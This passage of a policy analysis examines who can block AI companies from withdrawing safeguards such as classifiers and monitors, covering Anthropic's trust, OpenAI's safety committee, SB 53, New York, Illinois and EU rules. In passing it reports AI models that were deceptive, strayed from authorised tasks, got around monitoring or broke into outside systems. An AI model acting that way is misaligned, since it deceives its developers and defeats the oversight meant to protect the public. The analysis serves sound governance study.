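Anthropic's policy also requires the company to commission a review if a Risk Report covers highly capable models and its redactions leave readers unable to assess the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can make that judgement. On the natural reading, any one of them is enough, so the chief executive cannot prevent a review by disagreeing with the trustees. Anthropic could also let any of the four demand a review before it withdraws a safeguard.

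### The one decision that needs the trust's consent

When an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to move forward, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, so either can veto it. In that report, Anthropic concedes that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

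The trustees could use this veto to block some withdrawals. Suppose several rivals drop their biology classifiers, and Anthropic wants to drop its own, arguing that attackers will just use the rivals' models. The trustees could refuse to approve a report that depended on this marginal-risk argument.

However, the approval applies to a report that may appear months after the change. It is also unclear whether running an existing model with fewer safeguards counts as a decision to "move forward", or how large a part the comparison must play to be "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer would probably settle both questions, so the trust might never get the chance to refuse. If Anthropic required the approval before such a change took effect, the trust would have a narrow but real veto over withdrawing safeguards.

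### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closer to having a general veto. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in exchange for commitments on safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out terms in a statement of no objection. The committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require OpenAI to take measures that reduce risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own standards.

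The terms also separate the committee from the business. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, though the chair may attend the company board's meetings as an observer. When the company's directors decide safety or security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. A director therefore could not cite savings as a reason to withdraw a costly monitor.

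When staff withdraw a safeguard, the committee's power to require protective measures matters more than its power to halt a release. If staff switched off a classifier on a released model, the committee could order them to switch it back on. This is an interpretation, since the terms mention halting releases but not withdrawing safeguards. However, such an order would fit easily within the committee's remit, which covers OpenAI's practices in developing and releasing models.

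The committee might not hear of a withdrawal in time, but it could order the company to give notice before withdrawing any safeguard on a list. The order would not need a new law or a new version of the framework.

Being able to reverse a decision is different from having to approve it. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* (2023) criticised the first version of OpenAI's framework for having no veto points. Under that version, leadership decided whether to proceed or halt, and the board could reverse either decision. Mowshowitz wanted a risky release to need agreement from the technical team, the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board, so that any one of them could stop it. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers could advise against the fatal launch but could not veto it.

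The difference between approving a decision beforehand and reversing it afterwards is larger for a withdrawal than for a release. When a release needs a committee's approval, the model stays unavailable while the committee deliberates. But if the committee can only reverse the withdrawal of a safeguard, the model runs without the safeguard until the committee finds out, meets and gives an order, and an attacker may need only a few hours to exploit its absence.

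### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI once shared a release veto with Microsoft, its largest investor. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve models above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4, before either company released them.

Microsoft bypassed the board at least once. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model. It later confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it afterwards.

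Microsoft's test was a release to real users, the kind of decision the board existed to approve. Withdrawing a safeguard is easier to miss because there is no new product to notice. A joint board that wanted to control withdrawals would need a technical way to enforce its decisions, such as a setting that changes only when a person from each company approves it.

### Two releases held back in 2026

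OpenAI and Anthropic both held back new models in late 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of Astra planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

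Anthropic's decision was broader. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It was the second part of a September essay that called for a slowdown in AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

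The companies' frameworks gave both decisions to management, not to the board or the trustees, and management also explained them publicly. Neither case therefore tested a veto, which matters only when management wants to go ahead and someone else objects. A veto can also restrain management without being used. OpenAI's leaders may have expected the Safety and Security Committee to refuse a model that had failed the company's tests, and an outsider could not tell that apart from voluntary restraint.

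Commercial pressure was weaker in Anthropic's case than one might expect. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news and that it was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community. Because investors welcomed the pause, it is weak evidence of what management would do if caution cost the company money.

A pause on new releases also doesn't restrict changes to existing models. On the day Amodei published his essay, Anthropic could have relaxed a classifier on a model already in use without breaking its word about new ones. The same managers can end the pause, and they would need the trust's consent only if they relied heavily on a comparison with rivals.

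### A proposal for a protected veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), proposes a formal veto that does not depend on management's goodwill. It would let a committee stop the transfer or use of AI research when there is a credible risk of military use, abusive surveillance or a breach of international law. The veto would not cover research itself or its publication. Universities could write it into licences, and funders could make it a condition of grants.

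The proposal includes a sample charter for a university. Its committee would have eight members: three researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Five votes would be enough for a veto, and the committee would have 30 days to decide. A researcher could appeal to a separate board, which could reverse the decision for an error of fact or procedure. Members would have legal protection against retaliation.

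Sahoo and colleagues support the idea with a mathematical model of shared responsibility. If *n* people share a decision and each has a probability α of coordinating with the next, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(*n* − 1)/*n*. With their default values of six people and a probability of 0.95, that share is about 13%. They set it to 100% when there is a veto. The model explains why shared responsibility can fail, but it is not evidence that a veto works, because it assumes that a veto is perfectly enforceable.

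The proposed veto does not mention the withdrawal of safeguards, but it could apply to a withdrawal indirectly, through a licence. Suppose a university licenses a face-recognition system on condition that the buyer keeps a filter against searches for political protesters. Removing the filter would breach the licence, and the university could detect the removal by using its right to audit the buyer. If the licence restricted only the purpose of the system, the buyer could remove the filter without breaching the licence.

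The charter gives more detail on how to lift a protection. The committee would review every veto once a year and could revise it if circumstances had changed or the veto was not working. Except on appeal, the committee would therefore decide whether to remove a restriction it had imposed. This is close to a same-review rule, although the charter does not specify whether lifting a veto takes five votes, as imposing one does.

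### How a veto affects appointments

Giving a role a veto may change who is appointed to it. In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash suggested giving the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the head of its Preparedness team a veto over developing and releasing models. Akash argued that if either of them believed a model was unacceptably likely to cause a catastrophe, that was a good reason not to proceed, even if the chief executive disagreed.

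A commenter on the post replied that the company might choose different people if the role carried a veto. A chief executive might appoint a cautious expert to an advisory role but prefer someone more agreeable for a role with a veto. The right comparison is therefore between a cautious expert who can only advise and a more agreeable person who can veto.

Suppose managers plan ten dangerous withdrawals. The expert notices eight and talks the managers out of half of those, so she stops four. The agreeable person notices only three but can block all three, so the veto makes things worse. If the expert could persuade the managers only a quarter of the time, she would stop two, and the veto would be better.

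One reply is to stop letting the people whom a veto restrains appoint those who hold it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, so the objection applies fully to them. It applies less to Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors. Sahoo and colleagues address a related complaint, that nobody elected the people who would hold a veto, by recommending elections or transparent appointments, with fixed terms and public records. These rules make it harder to pick someone easily influenced, but they don't ensure that the person chosen can spot a weak safeguard.

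A company could also give the expert an advisory post, with the right to take her concerns directly to a separate body that holds the veto. Management would then have less reason to avoid appointing her, though she could still cause it trouble. Anthropic already has part of this arrangement, since its trustees can call on outside experts they have approved. The trustees would still need the power to keep a safeguard in place while those experts worked.

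## What AI laws and official codes require when safeguards change

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, but none requires a developer to get official permission before withdrawing a safeguard. The three states require a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and give reasons for changing it. The EU comes closer to regulating the safeguards themselves, because its AI Act requires developers to control severe risks whatever their frameworks contain.

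| | If a developer weakens a safeguard | If it changes its framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No specific duty, unless the framework promised the safeguard | Publish the new text and the reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
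| Illinois's SB 315, framework duties from January 2028 | As in California, with a yearly outside audit | As in California | As in New York |
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice | Update the report on the model if the case for accepting its risks no longer holds | Record the change and give the EU's AI Office the new text within five business days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

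State attorneys general enforce the framework duties in the American laws, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act. All the duties in the table fall on developers. The freight company uses agents built on another company's model, so it could switch off its monitor without breaching any of these duties.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The Act addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure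 more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a biology classifier on every request. If it switches off the classifier without amending the framework, it breaks the law, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If it deletes the promise first, it can switch off the classifier lawfully, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", it can probably drop the classifier without amending or publishing anything.

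The developer has 30 days after a change to publish its reasons, so the rule gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand. The developer could delete the promise on 1 March, switch the classifier off that afternoon and publish its reasons on 31 March.

SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This might cover some safeguard withdrawals, but a classifier is usually separate from the model, so removing it doesn't modify the model. Each developer's framework must explain how the developer decides that a modification is substantial. A careful developer could write there that losing a major safeguard counts, though the Act doesn't require this.

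The incident-reporting rules have a similar gap. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. If a manager switches off the same monitoring, the developer does not have to report it as an incident, even though the loss of protection may be greater.

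Employees may be the best source of information about the withdrawal of a safeguard. The Act protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents when they tell the attorney general about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. A board could therefore learn of a withdrawal that management never mentioned. The protection is narrower once the company has amended its framework, because the employee can no longer report the withdrawal as a violation and needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial.

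A company that kept advertising a classifier after switching it off would also risk breaching the ban on materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Saying nothing would be less risky, because a statement that was true when made probably doesn't become an offence when the facts change.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract required the developer to exempt that body from a safeguard it had promised in its framework to apply to every user, the developer could probably do so without breaching state law.

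### Why a company can amend the framework it must follow

A duty to keep a promise does not protect other people if whoever made the promise can cancel it, as developers can under SB 53. The attorney general can compare a company's conduct with the framework in force at the time, but the Act sets no earlier version or outside standard as a minimum. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

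The developer can't delete the whole framework, because the Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the company applies protections and reviews them before a release. But the developer can cover those subjects in less detail. The Act also sets no standard that the justification for a change must meet. If a developer honestly wrote that "the classifier cost too much," the attorney general would have no ground under the Act to sue over that reason.

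The duty may even discourage detail, because it gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep specific promises out of the one document that the state can enforce. A company that promises to run a particular classifier risks a penalty if it stops, but it runs little risk if it promises only to take suitable measures.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum penalty with Anthropic's revenue, then reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a month without a promised classifier might be one violation or thirty. Even thirty maximum penalties would equal about 13 hours of revenue. The Act also provides for a fine but not for an order to switch the classifier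 back on.

Still, the need to amend the framework and publish a reason is a real obstacle to a manager acting alone.

### Separate documents for the law

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its most detailed commitments, as a voluntary policy. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. By this account, the commitments that are enforceable under SB 53 are vague.

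When Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025, it said the voluntary policy would still describe what it thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. This is reasonable, since a company that could be fined over every experimental promise might make fewer of them. But it gives the law less control over withdrawals of safeguards. The promise to "maintain or improve" protections against weapons misuse appears in the voluntary policy, so breaking it would breach the framework duty only if the compliance framework contains a matching promise.

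An attorney general might argue that Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy also counts as a framework under SB 53. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the policy fits that definition. Anthropic would reply that the Act refers to one framework and that it has published one for that purpose. Anthropic's argument seems stronger, since the Act leaves it to the developer to write and publish the framework.

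OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Its Frontier Governance Framework serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework and gives much the same reason as Anthropic, that this framework covers practices beyond legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently.

Under its compliance framework, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. The framework doesn't mention the loss of an important safeguard, though it is an obvious condition to list.

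Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to this framework, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and the company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Oversight is weaker than approval, and the framework doesn't specify whether directors see an update before it takes effect. If they do, the committee could use its existing power to require protective measures before the company acts on the update.

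### New York and Illinois

New York's law originally went further than California's. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul objected at the time that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law also requires developers to follow a framework they write themselves, with the same 30-day rule for changing it.

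The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires it to describe only how the developer approaches each one. Because New York's frameworks must be more detailed, more withdrawals of safeguards would require a published amendment. The Act also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to require developers to report major withdrawals, without waiting for the legislature.

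The office could also use disclosure statements to track safeguards. Every large developer must file one before it operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew it when the information in it materially changes. The statement must include details of ownership and contacts, and any other information the office requires. If the office required a list of major safeguards, a developer that dropped one would have to file again. The penalty for operating without a current statement is a trivial $1,000 a day, but the state would at least learn of the change when a developer filed.

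Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The framework duty and the audits begin a year later, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

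The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents. Its report must describe and explain material deviations from the law's requirements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

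Such an audit could expose a developer that promised a classifier and quietly turned it off, although perhaps not until many months later. If the developer had amended its framework first, the audit would expose little, because the auditor checks compliance and the developer would be complying. Gallagher makes this point about Anthropic's compliance framework, which is so easy to follow that an auditor would probably find the company had followed it. The review of internal controls is more promising, because an auditor could ask who can switch off a safeguard and whether anyone has to agree, and the answer would be published, subject to redactions.

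### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from those models. Companies can't amend this legal duty, so a developer that withdrew a safeguard and left a serious risk uncontrolled could be in breach even if it had first rewritten its own safety framework.

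The Code of Practice is one way to comply, and companies may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on the same site.

A signatory to the Code must keep its framework up to date and record how and why it changed. A sample framework by METR (2025), built from the Code's measures, has separate parts for the events that trigger a review, the contents of the review and the changelog. Signatories must show each update to the AI Office, which supervises them for the Commission, but they need not wait for the Office's consent.

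A model report sets out a developer's risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for accepting the risk that remains. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe those reasons no longer hold. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish a new assessment and report before making the change available on the market.

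This is the closest any of these instruments comes to requiring a review before withdrawal. It is less certain to apply to a classifier, which may not be part of the model. The chapter covers models, not complete AI systems, but it also calls for signatories to consider the surrounding software when they assess and mitigate risk. If a developer relied on a classifier to justify releasing a model, removing the classifier would undermine that justification, as it would under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer could still argue that it had changed the system and not the model, and would then have to send the AI Office an update only within a reasonable time afterwards.

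A general principle in the same chapter also counts against weakening a safeguard. Appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer could replace an elaborate classifier with a simple one, but would need good evidence that the simple one was enough.

OpenAI's compliance framework shows how one company interprets the rules on reports. OpenAI promises to update a report if something materially undermines the basis for accepting a model's risks, such as further training, new uses or serious incidents. Removing a safeguard isn't among its examples, but the general wording covers it. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. If a model lost a classifier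 but gained no abilities, this review would not lead to an update, so OpenAI would have to make one under its general commitment.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model and order a recall. The Act also lets it require a developer to add safeguards when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, so it could order a company to restore a safeguard it had withdrawn. The Commission can also make commitments binding if a developer offers them during talks. A safeguard covered by a binding commitment would be much harder to withdraw than one in a framework, because the company could no longer release itself from the commitment.

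A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the Commission, like OpenAI's board, can act only after it learns that a safeguard has been withdrawn.

### Proposals and commitments from 2026

In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The break-in had not triggered the Act's disclosure rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wants the Act to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

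The request would change who controls one safeguard, though it doesn't mention withdrawing safeguards. A developer can delete a promise to monitor from its own framework, but if a statute required monitoring, a company that switched off all monitoring of a model in training would break the law however it had worded its framework. The protection would be narrow, since OpenAI defines the incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. A developer could also weaken its monitoring a good deal and still claim to be doing some.

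The White House Accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Forming a team or hiring an auditor does not in itself give either a veto over withdrawing safeguards, but the standards could require the safety team to approve the removal of a major safeguard and the auditor to confirm that it did.

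A federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would give the government the power to block models. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), officials would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Most safeguard withdrawals raise the chance of harm without making it imminent, so the government could rarely use this power against them. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Depending on the new wording, the bill could end the states' requirement to publish reasons within 30 days.

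### When governments withdraw their own rules

Governments can also revoke official rules. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department, by executive order, to require reports from companies training the most powerful models, including the results of safety tests and the measures protecting the models from theft. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

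Adopting and withdrawing the order each required only a president's signature, so having the same requirement for both did not make the order stable. A statute is harder to remove because a legislature has to vote to repeal it. Federal agencies usually have to follow a formal process to repeal a regulation, and a court can review their reasons, as one did when the government withdrew a car safety rule.

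Congress could cancel SB 53's duties without California's consent, because the law does not apply where federal law overrides it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and according to Gallagher it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks to replace them.

A legal duty can also lapse without any vote. The three state laws cover only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. If a developer replaces such a model with one that is equally capable and risky but took less computing power to train, the framework duty may no longer apply. California has asked its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

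### Disclosure or approval

The American laws rely on disclosure because their supporters doubt that officials can write good technical rules. The California State Assembly, in its analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, called the bill "light-touch" and described transparency as its way of holding developers accountable. Gallagher reports policy writer Dean Ball's argument that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead.

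An approval rule for withdrawals would run into the same difficulty. Officials would have to judge whether a new classifier was weaker than the old one, which takes skilled staff and access to the model. A safeguard that blocked legitimate medical research might have to stay on until they decided. Companies also adjust their safeguards constantly, and an office that had to approve every change would soon approve most of them without reading them.

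Strict rules can distort a company's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that its earlier binding commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. A developer that knew it would need permission to remove a safeguard might feel similar pressure to describe the safeguard vaguely or not to adopt it.

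Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that companies have done badly at writing their own. She suggests a model from accounting in the United States, where a private board of experts writes the standards for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such body exists yet for AI, but under either arrangement a developer couldn't lower the standard by amending its own document.

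Disclosure also works only if somebody can act on it. The Midas Project could criticise Anthropic's two documents because both were public. If a company publishes an honest but poor reason for dropping a safeguard, though, a state attorney general has no case under these laws, so pressure has to come from customers, investors or staff.

Officials' limited expertise is a better argument against having them design safeguards than against having them review the withdrawal of one. The developer has already explained in its report what the safeguard does and why the release depended on it, so an official could start by asking what has changed. The number of cases could also be manageable if the rule covered only safeguards on which a release depended and only the 5 to 15 companies that the Code's drafters had in mind. Officials would still need to recognise a bad answer, and they would need a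 way to let a company switch off a misfiring safeguard at once and explain why afterwards.

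## The record of safeguards weakened, kept and added

Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems and how it protects whistleblowers. The indicators cover six areas. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

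| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause the development or release of a model that came close to a danger level before suitable safeguards were ready. Some of the four now make a pause depend on what their rivals do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

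These are rule changes, and a company can delete a pledge to pause without changing the classifiers and monitors on the models it already runs. The grades don't separate changes to rules from changes to working safeguards, so OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is not evidence that it switched off any safeguards. The fall may also reflect two indicators the institute had added since the previous edition, on safety incidents and military use.

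The only vetoes the reviewers discussed were over releases. They wanted OpenAI's leadership to lose its power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. None of the index's main recommendations concerns who may withdraw a safeguard.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. A less concerned panel might have given higher grades, but it would have found the same deletions in the policies. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers choose their own safety controls. Publishing the weights also limits any veto, since nobody at Mistral can then stop a customer from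 removing a safeguard.

### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit founded in 2024, follows individual promises more closely. Its Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Staff compare a policy with what the company has released or published, and sometimes ask the company to explain.

Gallagher gives an example from Google. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update materially increases performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a Google spokesperson said the earlier ones still applied, and later said Google had done more. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its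 own documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

Gallagher reports two other apparent violations:

- xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High capability in cybersecurity, and acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard for misalignment safeguards, which guard against a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it owed those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own over long periods.

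OpenAI's framework gives some support to both readings of the rule. It requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability. Autonomy appears in the accompanying description of the risk but not in the requirement itself.

No company in these cases withdrew a safeguard that was already running. Google may have skipped an evaluation, xAI released a model that its own rule appeared to forbid, and OpenAI may have failed to adopt a safeguard. Gallagher's remaining case, Anthropic's February 2026 policy, is a rule change. A tracker that starts from published policies will tend to find events like these rather than withdrawals, because a company that switches off a classifier may not have to publish anything.

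The Midas Project also campaigns. It presses companies to correct course when it finds them backtracking, and it has organised an open letter to OpenAI with more than 10,000 signatures. It has little reason to log the many promises that companies keep, so the number of entries on its dashboard would be a poor guide to how often companies break them.

### Anthropic narrows a security standard

In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing the weights of its models. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not aim to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a government's control. Version 2.2 of the policy, in force from 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which Anthropic called a minor revision.

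Suppose a skilled engineer with access to the weights decides to copy and sell them. The standard used to cover her, because she wasn't working for a government, but under the new wording Anthropic could meet it even if its controls would not stop her.

Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into operation later the same month, so it lowered the requirement shortly before having to meet it. Because the protections weren't yet running, Anthropic withdrew nothing, and a veto over withdrawals would not have applied. Stopping the change would have required a veto over changes to the policy's text.

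Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work on the policy, later said staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protection against even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. By his account, the footnote corrected a promise Anthropic couldn't have kept. The company would have been more convincing if it had made the correction well before the deadline.

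### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new texts. Both work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI, but the analysis gives their own views. They found several weaker commitments:

- Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks at an acceptable level.
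- Security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing model weights became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously presented it as its own commitment.
- Anthropic no longer promises a written case that it has reduced the risks once a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It kept only a higher threshold for AI research.
- Nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations no longer appear among the risks. Sabotage by an AI system is a new category.

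On 10 February, two weeks before the new version of the policy changed the research threshold, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old one, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. If a later model had crossed the threshold under the old policy, the company would have had to provide the written case.

Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had reversed its starting point. The old policy started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. So if nobody can tell how careful rivals are, Anthropic can now stay with the weaker safeguards, whereas the old policy would have kept it to the stronger ones.

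Anthropic's old promise to pause always had an exception. The first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This made the pause easier to avoid 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

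According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Version 3.0 of its policy still committed the company to the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund compared policies, so they could establish that Anthropic still promised these protections, but not how well each one worked.

The company also published more than before. Version 3.0 introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for the coming months and years. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, and it has already revised some of them. In July 2026 it wrote that it had become sceptical that isolated networks, which are cut off from outside connections, would be feasible within one to two years, though it still planned to finish the first phase of that work (Anthropic, 2026).

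### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year. His best-known reason is the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since a model that crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause or slowdown. He saw similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

He also thought that Anthropic could not reach the next level of security in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no other plausible way to protect the weights from government-backed thieves by then. A pause by Anthropic alone would give the lead to less careful companies, some of which would welcome the opportunity.

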